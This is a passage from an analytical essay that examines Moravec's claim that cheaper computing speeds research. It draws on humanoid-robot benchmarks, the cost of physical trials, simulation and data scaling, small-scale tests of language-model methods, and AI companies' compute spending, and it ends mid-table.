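Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports an independent test from November 2026 in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

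Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports the results. The best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a model succeeded in moving a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. Five practice runs are very few, and a program trained only to load dishwashers might do much better. But these models could write large programs and solve hard mathematical problems, and in this test little of that ability carried over to controlling the robot's hands.

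Companies report better figures for their own machines. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the California company Figure said in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes they had never entered. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that outside scientists had not yet reviewed the results. If a robot completes each chore 56 percent of the time and the failures are independent, it will complete three in a row about 18 percent of the time.

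Moravec wanted much greater reliability. He had found that industrial customers accepted a mobile robot only if it worked for at least six months without getting stuck, getting lost or falling down the stairs. A robot that does one chore a day needs a failure rate of about 1 in 260 to have an even chance of lasting that long. Figure's robots failed 44 times in 100, though a badly folded towel is less serious than a fall down the stairs.

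BMW's pilot with an earlier Figure robot was closer to commercial work. In about 1,250 hours during 2025, the robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or about 72 an hour. This is useful evidence of endurance, but only in one repetitive job in a factory that BMW had fitted with extra safety barriers. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Chinese household robot heated some chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes. This is weaker evidence, because the maker used a model apartment and we can't tell from one success how often the robot would fail. The maker had also placed a first batch of 100 robots in household tests.

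Driverless cars have come further. In October 1995, Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V drove itself for more than 95 percent of a trip from Washington to San Diego, using a 25-MIPS laptop. By 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were operating in several American cities, with people ready to guide them remotely when the cars met something unfamiliar. At a doubling every seventeen months, computing power per dollar had grown about two-million-fold over those thirty years. But developers of a car that can handle 95 percent of a journey still have to find out which unusual situations it needs to learn about. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 hours of driving, they should expect to drive about 10,000 hours to see it once, however fast their computers are.

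### The cost of a physical trial

The reply's second premise, that faster machines make each test cheaper, is plainly true for a digit-reading network, because nearly the whole cost of testing one is computing. Besides computing, a robot trial takes time on an expensive machine, wears out its parts, and needs a person to supervise it and put the objects back where they started. Cheaper chips don't reduce these other costs.

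Suppose a trial costs $10, of which $2, or 20 percent, is for computing. A budget of $1,000 buys 100 trials. If the price of computing halves, each trial costs $9 and the budget buys 111. Even if computing becomes free, each trial still costs $8 and the budget buys 125, only 1.25 times the original number. In general, free computing multiplies the number of trials by 1/(1 − s), where s is computing's share of the original cost. For a tenfold increase, that share would have to be at least 90 percent.

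*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) lists broken hardware as one of the main difficulties OpenAI's engineers faced when they taught a humanlike robot hand to turn a block to one position after another. Repairs took time and often changed how the robot behaved. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one rotation, or completed 50 rotations. In ten trials, the hand completed between 1 and 50 rotations, with an average of 18.8 and a standard deviation of 17.1.

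With results this variable, ten trials give little evidence of whether a small change has helped. The team would have needed more than 300 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of one-fifth by the usual statistical standard. Each trial could take over an hour if the hand did well. Moravec had faced a similar delay with his camera-guided vehicle in the 1970s. Faster computers removed most of that delay, but they can't make a hand turn a block 1,000 times faster.

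The results were also hard to repeat. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that when OpenAI later reran the same control program, the average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. The team thought this was probably because the robot and its surroundings had changed. A program for reading digits gives the same result on the same images years later, so researchers can build on old experiments without redoing them.

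The 20 percent in the calculation is an assumption, and computing can account for much more when a large language model controls the robot. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, typically taking 16.6 minutes, and the AI processing cost $164.34 per attempt. Robocurve then changed the control software so that the model could send several commands without waiting for a new response to each. All ten attempts succeeded, typically in four minutes, at a processing cost of $12.72 each. If we add a supervisor at $50 an hour and ignore wear on the arms, computing still makes up about four-fifths of the cost of an attempt with the new software. If computing were free, the same money would pay for nearly five times as many attempts. But Robocurve had already cut the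 processing cost by more than 90 percent by improving the software, without changing the model.

### Nobody had recorded what hands do

Expensive trials would matter less if robots could learn from records of past work, as language models learn from text. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. He pointed out that robots need rarer data, in which video is matched with the commands that moved the robot's motors. The largest such collection reported at the time covered about one year.

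Goldberg remarked that at this rate a collection the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years. That assumes a constant rate, but companies can collect data faster by buying more robots. If the total doubled every year, it would grow 100,000-fold in about seventeen years. If it grew tenfold every year, that would take five. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the company Generalist AI reported in 2025 that it had trained a model on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years. Goldberg's figure is more than 3,000 times larger. Nobody knows whether 100,000 years is the right target. A model that has already learned about cups from pictures may need less practice with them, while delicate work may need more.

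People produce most robot data by teleoperation, which means repeatedly steering a robot by remote control through each movement. Goldberg doubted that existing video could replace teleoperation. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers from flat images. He preferred to put robots to work at narrow jobs and keep the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, had collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Each robot sorted roughly 500 packages per hour and, by his account, dropped a few of them, a failure rate of around 1 percent. Moravec's plan was also to have commercial robots pay for research, but this started later than he expected and with much more specialized machines.

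The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had spent generations finding good ways to record and transmit them. We have no such tradition for touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment he cites, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took about four times as long.

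She still lit the match, slowly, using her eyes and her remaining sense of force. The experiment therefore shows that touch makes handling faster and more reliable, but it doesn't prove that a robot must have it. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved. Huang has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips that robot developers use.

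In 1999 Moravec wrote that mechanical arms adequate for manual work already existed and that only the artificial brain lagged behind. Brooks answers that most robots still use two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. If Brooks is right, inadequate hands also held robots back, and Moravec was wrong to blame only the brain. Robot hands have become cheaper. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, lists Carnegie Mellon's LEAP Hand at $2,000, but that hand has no touch sensors.

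Teleoperation can help separate problems with a robot's body from problems with its program. If a person can do a job through the robot's cameras and hands, the body is good enough and the program is at fault. People already fold towels this way, so Moravec seems to be right about towels. For finer work, the operator has little sense of touch and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. A faster computer would not help there, because even a human brain can't do the job with that equipment.

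### Can simulation replace the robot?

A hardware optimist's best answer is to replace physical trials with simulated ones. In 2018 OpenAI trained its robot hand in a simulator running on 384 machines, each with 16 processor cores, and used eight graphics processors to adjust the network. Nobody had to repair the hand or pick up the block, and the system produced about two years of simulated experience per hour, as much as 17,500 real hands working without a break.

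OpenAI's simulator did not exactly reproduce the robot hand's friction, flexing and loose joints. A program trained in a single simulated world learned to turn the block after about three years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours, but its median score on the real hand was zero. OpenAI therefore varied the friction, sizes, weights and delays at random, so that the program had to cope with many slightly different worlds. Training now took about 100 simulated years, or 50 hours, and the median rose to 13 rotations on the real hand, compared with the maximum of 50 in simulation. The added variation required over thirty times as much computing and only partly made up for not knowing exactly how the real hand behaved.

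The 2019 Rubik's Cube project used 64 V100 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 cores each for several months. At the $10,000 apiece that Carlsmith reported, the graphics processors alone would have cost $640,000. The hand accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, which would have taken a thousand real hands 13 years if none broke. That is about an eighth of Goldberg's 100,000 years, and all of it went into training one hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

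OpenAI's new method automatically widened the range of simulated worlds whenever the program had mastered the current range. The team tested it on the earlier block task. Each version had 500 simulated trials and ten physical ones. Each score is the average number of rotations, out of 50.

| How the simulated worlds varied | Training time | Score in simulation | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
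| Ranges set by people | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, later | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, later still | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest and largest run | not given | 46.7 | 32.0 |

These results support both sides. More computing clearly helped, since the score on the robot rose from 1.4 to 32.0 as training became longer and larger. But a better idea also helped greatly without more computing. The methods in the first and fourth rows had the same training time and settings, and the automatic one scored about five times as high on the robot. Physical trials were still necessary because the hand-set method scored slightly higher in simulation but far lower on the robot. A researcher who relied on the simulator would have chosen the wrong method.

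Cheaper computing later let more laboratories do this kind of research. *DeXtreme* (2022) taught a robot hand to turn a block using three ordinary cameras. The hand cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's, and the computing was cheaper by orders of magnitude. The experiment had become affordable in only four years, but the task was still to turn a block.

Goldberg thinks simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but badly for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots have improved faster at tasks that researchers can simulate realistically, which fits his view. Fung, in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, reports that at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games a robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, while no robot could reliably handle the whole laundry process. Running may also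 be the easier task, as Fung points out, because the track is predictable, while a shirt changes shape whenever somebody picks it up.

### Does more robot data solve the problem?

Several teams have recently reported that robots improve steadily as developers train them on more recorded experience. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), one robot type's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1 percent with 300 hours of training data to 27.3 percent with 5,000 hours and 44.1 percent with 30,000. The improvement had not leveled off, but training on the larger collections also used more computing, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady gains as training data from nine kinds of robot increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

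Pooling data from different robots reduces the number of trials each new machine needs. In the GE-Act experiments, a second robot had only 1.2 hours of its own data for turning objects over. It never succeeded when the shared collection was small, but succeeded in 20 percent of trials when the collection reached 30,000 hours. The gain is limited because robots have different bodies. A humanoid reaching across a table, unlike a fixed arm, has to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling over.

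Robots improve steadily with more demonstrations, but slowly. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot's average score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 with 1 million, where 1 is perfect. The shortfall fell from 0.53 to 0.42, so ten times as many demonstrations removed about a fifth of it. If the trend continued, halving the remaining shortfall would raise the score to 0.79 but take about 1,000 times as many demonstrations, or a billion. At one minute each, these would take 1,900 years of continuous robot time. A thousand robots could produce them in two years, but people would have to operate and maintain all those robots.

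These trends come from a few points, and better methods could make each demonstration more useful. Developers can also use cheaper sources of data. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person human video and found that real robots handled objects better as the amount of video grew. This counts against Brooks's view that video is the wrong data, at least for the tasks it tested. In *UniWAM* (2026), which also used human video, the extra recordings began to help only when the training data reached about 1,000 hours. A laboratory with 500 hours would have concluded that human video did not help, much as researchers with small image collections would have rejected the Vision Transformer.

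More data can help robots cope with new rooms and objects without making them more precise, according to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), because precision depends on the quality of the recorded movements. *Physical AI* reviews a study in which extra demonstrations in familiar places eventually stopped helping, while practice in new places and with new objects kept helping. Someone therefore has to keep moving the robots to new places, which takes labor and time.

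Figure's home trials give the strongest sign that abundant data can shorten the search for robot software. Its robot's success rate rose from 9 to 56 percent when the company trained the same program on records of human behavior before training it on the same task-specific data. Processing those records takes a lot of computing, but Figure had to collect them first.

### Were the robots' own computers too slow?

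A hardware optimist can also argue that Moravec underestimated the computing power a robot needs. Generalist AI found that models with about a billion adjustable settings stopped improving as it added more data, while models with seven billion or more kept improving. If that is generally true, researchers with small computers could not have made good use of a large collection of robot data even if they had one.

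A network of this kind does about two operations per setting for each word or image patch it processes. If a robot's cameras supply 500 patches at a time, then by a rough calculation, a model with seven billion settings needs about 7 trillion operations to make one decision. The 5,000-MIPS computer that Moravec specified for the first generation of robots would take 23 minutes. To make ten decisions a second, the robot would need 70 million MIPS, which is close to Moravec's figure for a human brain. That much computing power was not available for $1,600 until the 2020s.

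By the requirements Moravec stated in advance, the first generation of robots is more than twenty years overdue. The optimist says robotics has hardly been late, but takes the computing requirement from programs that happen to work now, which makes almost any delay look short. A smaller program, perhaps one with better ideas, may be able to do housework on a much slower machine.

The computer also doesn't have to fit inside the robot. In 1999 Moravec was already planning a robot with a laptop on board and a wireless link to a faster machine. Engineers can likewise use a data center, or have the model plan several movements at once, as Robocurve did. These arrangements can cause delays, but because they exist, battery size and chip weight can't explain most of robots' failure to load a washing machine.

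### A narrower reply

The slow progress of robotics refutes Moravec's timetable and his expectation that robots would lead the way to general intelligence. It does not refute the third premise of his reply, that researchers who can run more tests find working programs sooner, because robotics researchers could never run nearly as many tests as cheap computing allowed in vision and language. The second premise fails for robotics because faster computers did not make physical trials much cheaper. His reply therefore applies only where trials are mostly computation or where researchers can replace them with trials that are.

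Moravec may still have been right that computing power limited how fast robots improved in the 1990s. Better hands or more practice do little for a robot that needs an hour to interpret one picture. Once faster chips had removed that delay, the other things that made trials slow or expensive mattered more, and further improvements in chips helped less.

Optimists could easily use this restriction as an excuse, declaring a field's trials too physical whenever its progress disappointed them. To prevent that, they would have to classify the field before seeing how quickly it advanced. They could measure computing's share of the cost of a trial, or check whether simulated trials rank programs in the same order as real ones. OpenAI's block-turning hand failed the second test in 2019. If simulators of manipulation come to pass it, and the narrower reply is right, capable hands should follow within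 a few years. If researchers then run billions of accurate simulated trials and still can't produce a robot that loads a dishwasher, McCarthy's explanation that they lack the necessary ideas will look much stronger.

Moravec proposed a similar test in 1999. He wrote that if he was wrong, people would someday find particular skills that robots could not acquire "even after they have enough computer power to match the whole brain". By his own estimate of the brain's computing power, an affordable computer matched it only around 2024, so it is too early to say that robots have failed his test. He did not mention what robots would need besides computing power. To fold shirts, they now appear to also need many years of recorded practice and better hands.

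## Can new methods be found in small, cheap experiments?

Even when trials consist only of computation, running more of them speeds up the search only if their results are informative. Developers of language models usually test a new idea on a small model first and hope the result carries over to frontier scale, the amount of training compute used for the most capable models of the day. If results often don't carry over, developers will discard good ideas and keep bad ones, however many trials they run.

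### How much computing inventors used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation was used to develop 36 methods found in the language models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the chips used.

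The amount of computation needed varies enormously. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors. One H800 chip at a quarter of its peak speed could repeat them in about two days. The experiments behind the Chinchilla scaling rule, which developers use to decide how large a model to train, took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP and would take the same chip over 13 years.

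Barnett then considered what researchers could have done with limited computing power. They could have developed about half of the methods with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, which are common AI chips.

The two limits exclude different methods. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, but several of these can be tested only on many chips at once. In Barnett's table, 18 methods took less than 10²¹ FLOP, and six of those ran on more hardware than eight H100s, so at most a third of the methods fall below both limits. The methods that needed less compute also tend to be older. Only three of the fourteen dated 2023 or 2024 took less than 10²¹ FLOP.

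The computation used by methods that needed substantial training grew 2.53-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. The cost of computing to develop such a method therefore nearly doubled every year, so the reply's second premise did not hold for these methods.

Barnett measured how much computing power researchers used, and they might have managed with less. But he could not count failed experiments, earlier work or the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. The failures matter most for Moravec's argument. If researchers tried twenty ideas for each one that worked, and each took a similar amount of computing power, the search used twenty times as much as the successful idea alone.

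Most researchers have modest equipment. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. Eight conferences accepted these papers between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four graphics processors, and the median project in a survey of authors lasted 123 days. Four A100s, the most common type, would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time if they ran at a quarter of their peak speed. That is roughly 80 times the computation in the Transformer paper, but 3 percent of that in the Chinchilla experiments.

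Institutions with more total computing speed tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, as the trials claim would predict. But these institutions may also have better-known researchers and more money for staff, and paper and citation counts don't measure discoveries. Hao and colleagues also compared accepted and rejected papers at one conference. Accepted papers used more computing on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

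Their data are also incomplete, because only about 17 percent of papers stated how many processors they used. Among 140 papers whose authors also answered the survey, 46 percent had reported fewer processors than the research used, sometimes because they left out experiments. Only 13 percent of the papers studied pre-training. Most examined or adapted existing models, often Meta's Llama. Four processors were enough partly because a company had already paid to train those models.

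### Methods that help more at larger scale

Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a result and a new one needs 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain is 3. The gain is about the same at every scale for some methods but grows with compute for others, so small experiments understate how much those methods help at large scale.

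Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call these two kinds compute-independent and compute-dependent. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million adjustable settings, and added one method at a time. Layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal signals within a moderate range, was their clearest compute-independent case. Its gain was 1.84 in the smaller model and 1.42 in the larger one.

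Multi-query attention was one of their compute-dependent cases. A Transformer compares words in several ways in parallel, and when generating text it normally stores separate information about earlier words for each way. Multi-query attention saves memory by storing one shared set. In the smaller model its gain was 0.67, meaning that the ordinary version reached the same error with two-thirds of the computation. In the larger model the gain rose to 0.93.

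A researcher who tested both methods on the smaller model would have kept layer normalization and dropped multi-query attention, which developers later adopted in several large models. But the two model sizes differ only by a factor of about two, and multi-query attention's gain never exceeded 1 in these tests. The published figures also conflict. In the larger model, multi-query attention had a slightly lower error than ordinary attention (3.535 against 3.542). By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, that should mean a gain of at least 1. Layer normalization's gain also changed with model size, falling as the model grew.

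Multi-query attention is attractive mainly because it lets a trained model generate text faster. Its inventor measured a twelvefold speedup on a small model in 2019, but developers had less reason to care about it until memory became a serious constraint in large models. Even when a model's small size isn't the problem, a cheap experiment can mislead people because they measure the wrong thing.

Josephson (2025), who co-wrote this work, drew a stronger conclusion from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He argued that the largest advances had needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate. This can be consistent with Barnett's figure for the Transformer, the largest advance on Sanderson and colleagues' list, because a method can be invented with little computing and show its full value only later. The Transformer matched the best earlier translation systems with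 a small fraction of the computation, from which Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. The original experiments showed that the design was better, but could not show how much better it would be in a model thousands of times larger.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Before the Transformer, many language programs used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text one word at a time and stores information about earlier words in a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can use every earlier word directly, and during training it processes all the words at once.

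In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as its rule for adjusting the weights or its way of marking word order. Most changes made training less than twice as efficient. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Researchers who test changes separately can therefore overestimate the combined gain.

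The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that is higher when a model predicts text badly. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict every word, and they put this minimum at 1.9. They fitted a simple formula to the rest, where C is training compute in FLOP:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Early Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

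The exponents mean that every tenfold increase in compute removes about 14 percent of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 19 percent of the Transformer's, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the formulas imply that an LSTM needs 14 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the budget for 2023, it needs about 1,400 times as much.

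A small test would therefore have shown which design was better but greatly understated its advantage. One H800 at a quarter of its peak speed performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 40 seconds. LeCun's typical workstation of the 1990s, at 10 million FLOP/s, would have needed more than 30 years. Most researchers could not have run this now tiny experiment when Moravec wrote his 1998 paper, so the case supports him, at least on whether researchers could have recognized the better design.

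### Larger models or more text?

The other large gain came from dividing computation better between model size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six FLOP per adjustable setting for each piece of text, so a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to train larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally, by a factor of 10 each in this example. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model the team trained to demonstrate it.

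Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's equation for the loss to calculate how much compute the newer rule saves. By their formula, it saves a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. They assume developers had been following Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

For the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to moving from LSTMs to Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla scaling and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they considered, for a total of roughly 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the team compared their logarithms, which is the same as counting doublings. The first two changes account for 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88 percent. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

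The 88 percent figure depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from 2026, criticizes the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude and leaving out improvements in training data. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by increasing and decreasing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain, so their importance is much better supported than the total.

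Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, suggests that the study may even understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a constant gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of a network into many subnetworks and use only a few of them for each word. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

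*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports new experiments on the missing factor. Patel and Han paired publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Better text gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes 3.7, measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests. Much of the improvement in text came from filtering. Developers can choose a filter by training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results, which is the kind of trial and error Moravec had in mind. But Patel and Han warned that small models may benefit more than larger ones from carefully chosen text, and that some recipe changes may help only larger models.

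### Two curves that cross

Small experiments are most harmful when they make the better method look worse. Suppose method A has an avoidable loss of 20 × C^(−0.05) and method B has one of 80 × C^(−0.08). B starts out worse but improves faster as C grows.

| Training compute | Avoidable loss, method A | Avoidable loss, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3.17 | 4.20 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.52 | 2.90 |
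| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.26 | 0.96 |

A laboratory that runs one test at 10¹⁸ FLOP will choose A. That is the right choice for a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, but at 10²⁴ FLOP, A would need almost 230 times as much compute as B to reach the same loss. Repeating the test a thousand times at 10¹⁸ FLOP would only make the laboratory more confident in A.

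Small experiments may mislead researchers about whether to filter training text. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but becomes harmful when there is enough of it. If that is right, small experiments will keep showing a benefit from filtering, even though large models should be trained without it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing each method at several small scales and fitting a curve to the results. In the example, B's avoidable loss is 32 percent higher than A's at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 24 percent higher at 10¹⁷ and 15 percent higher at 10¹⁸. The shrinking gap suggests that the curves will cross near 10²⁰. Each method's three runs take 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, about 1 percent of the compute for a single run at the crossing point.

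Tom Davidson made a similar objection to Josephson's argument, saying that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have. These runs can reveal a promising trend without a full-scale test. Both points fit the example. Fitting a curve greatly reduces the computing power needed for the search, but it still favors laboratories that can run experiments closer to the final scale.

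### When the fitted curve is wrong

Small measurement errors can move the predicted crossing a long way. If the laboratory measures B's avoidable loss 2 percent too low at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 2 percent too high at 10¹⁸, and draws a line through those two points, it will predict a crossing near 2 × 10²¹ instead of 10²⁰. It might then decide against using B in a model large enough for B to be the better method. More runs at the same scales would reduce such random errors, so cheap computing helps here.

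More runs do not help if the experiment has a systematic fault. Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves to a series of models and still recommended the wrong balance between model size and training data. Later researchers traced the error to the models' small sizes, a count that left out some of their parameters, and a warm-up period of the same length in every run. The mistake made little difference at the scales Kaplan's team tested, so it was hard to see in their own results.

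Each method also needs suitable settings at every size. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, separately for each design. They acknowledge that better settings could still change their results. Researchers long thought that a simple rule for adjusting weights was much worse than a popular alternative, but a later study found only a small difference with the right settings. Poor settings are especially likely to make a new method look worse than it is, because nobody has spent years learning to tune it, as people have with the method it is meant to replace.

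Curve fitting also needs some improvement to measure. DeepSeek's failed attempts at reinforcement learning on smaller models, for example, gave no trend to extend.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip that first appeared in 2017. If curves fitted to such small runs are reliable, researchers can find out cheaply which designs improve fastest, and the importance of scale hinders the search less than Josephson suggests. If not, small experiments are a poor guide to large models, but the 3,360-fold gain is also doubtful.

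## Is computing power now the bottleneck on AI research?

Gundlach and colleagues needed only eight old chips to compare LSTMs with Transformers, but the leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on research computing and want more than they can get. Many writers on AI now see computing power as the main limit on research, much as Moravec did in 1998. Moravec expected the limit to ease as computers became cheaper, but these writers expect it to persist because the experiments that settle important questions keep getting larger.

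### What AI companies spend

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI in 2024 on press reports of $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for running models for users. OpenAI was spreading its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI doubled the $1 billion to approximate what the company spent on research in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives the total of $5 billion for research and development, of which about a tenth paid for final training runs.

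That tenth is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks that one of the final runs, which produced GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The run would have cost about $130 million if all the low figures were right and $1.2 billion if all the high ones were, though either case is unlikely. The spending reports come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

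OpenAI's spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for research and development computing in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds, which Epoch AI says is roughly three times the company's 2025 budget.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its spending when it filed to sell shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, or 58 percent of operating expenses. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, almost five times as much as a year earlier. The filing does not separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs.

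The filing also shows how reliable estimates based on press reports are. Epoch AI had used such reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 computing costs at $6.8 billion, about 7 percent below the figure in the filing. Its estimate of the company's total expenses was almost a quarter too low.

The table compares computing costs with staff costs, in millions of dollars. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the two companies published when they sold shares.

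| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 5,000 | 1,800 | not given |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 5,930 | at most 3,020 | not given |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 |

Both Chinese companies spent about three times as much on research computing as on their entire staff, or a little less. In the model he sent Hanson in 1998, Moravec assumed that each researcher earned $100,000 a year and used a machine that cost the same amount. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At its early 2026 rate, the company was spending more than $2 million a year per employee on computing for research and training, and that count of employees includes lawyers and salespeople.

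Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should therefore spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent. Three companies are too few to show how much of the cost of research goes into finding out what works.

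### Why cheaper chips need not mean cheaper experiments

To find out whether a method helps the largest models, a researcher has to test it at that scale, or close enough to extrapolate. If companies scale up their largest models faster than their research computing, they can run fewer of these tests each year, however cheap chips become.

Suppose a company has enough research computing power to run ten experiments as large as its biggest training run. That computing power triples every year, while the biggest run grows fivefold. The number of full-size experiments it can run then falls by 40 percent a year, from ten to six in the first year.

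| Year | Research computing | Biggest training run | Full-size experiments | Experiments of the original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
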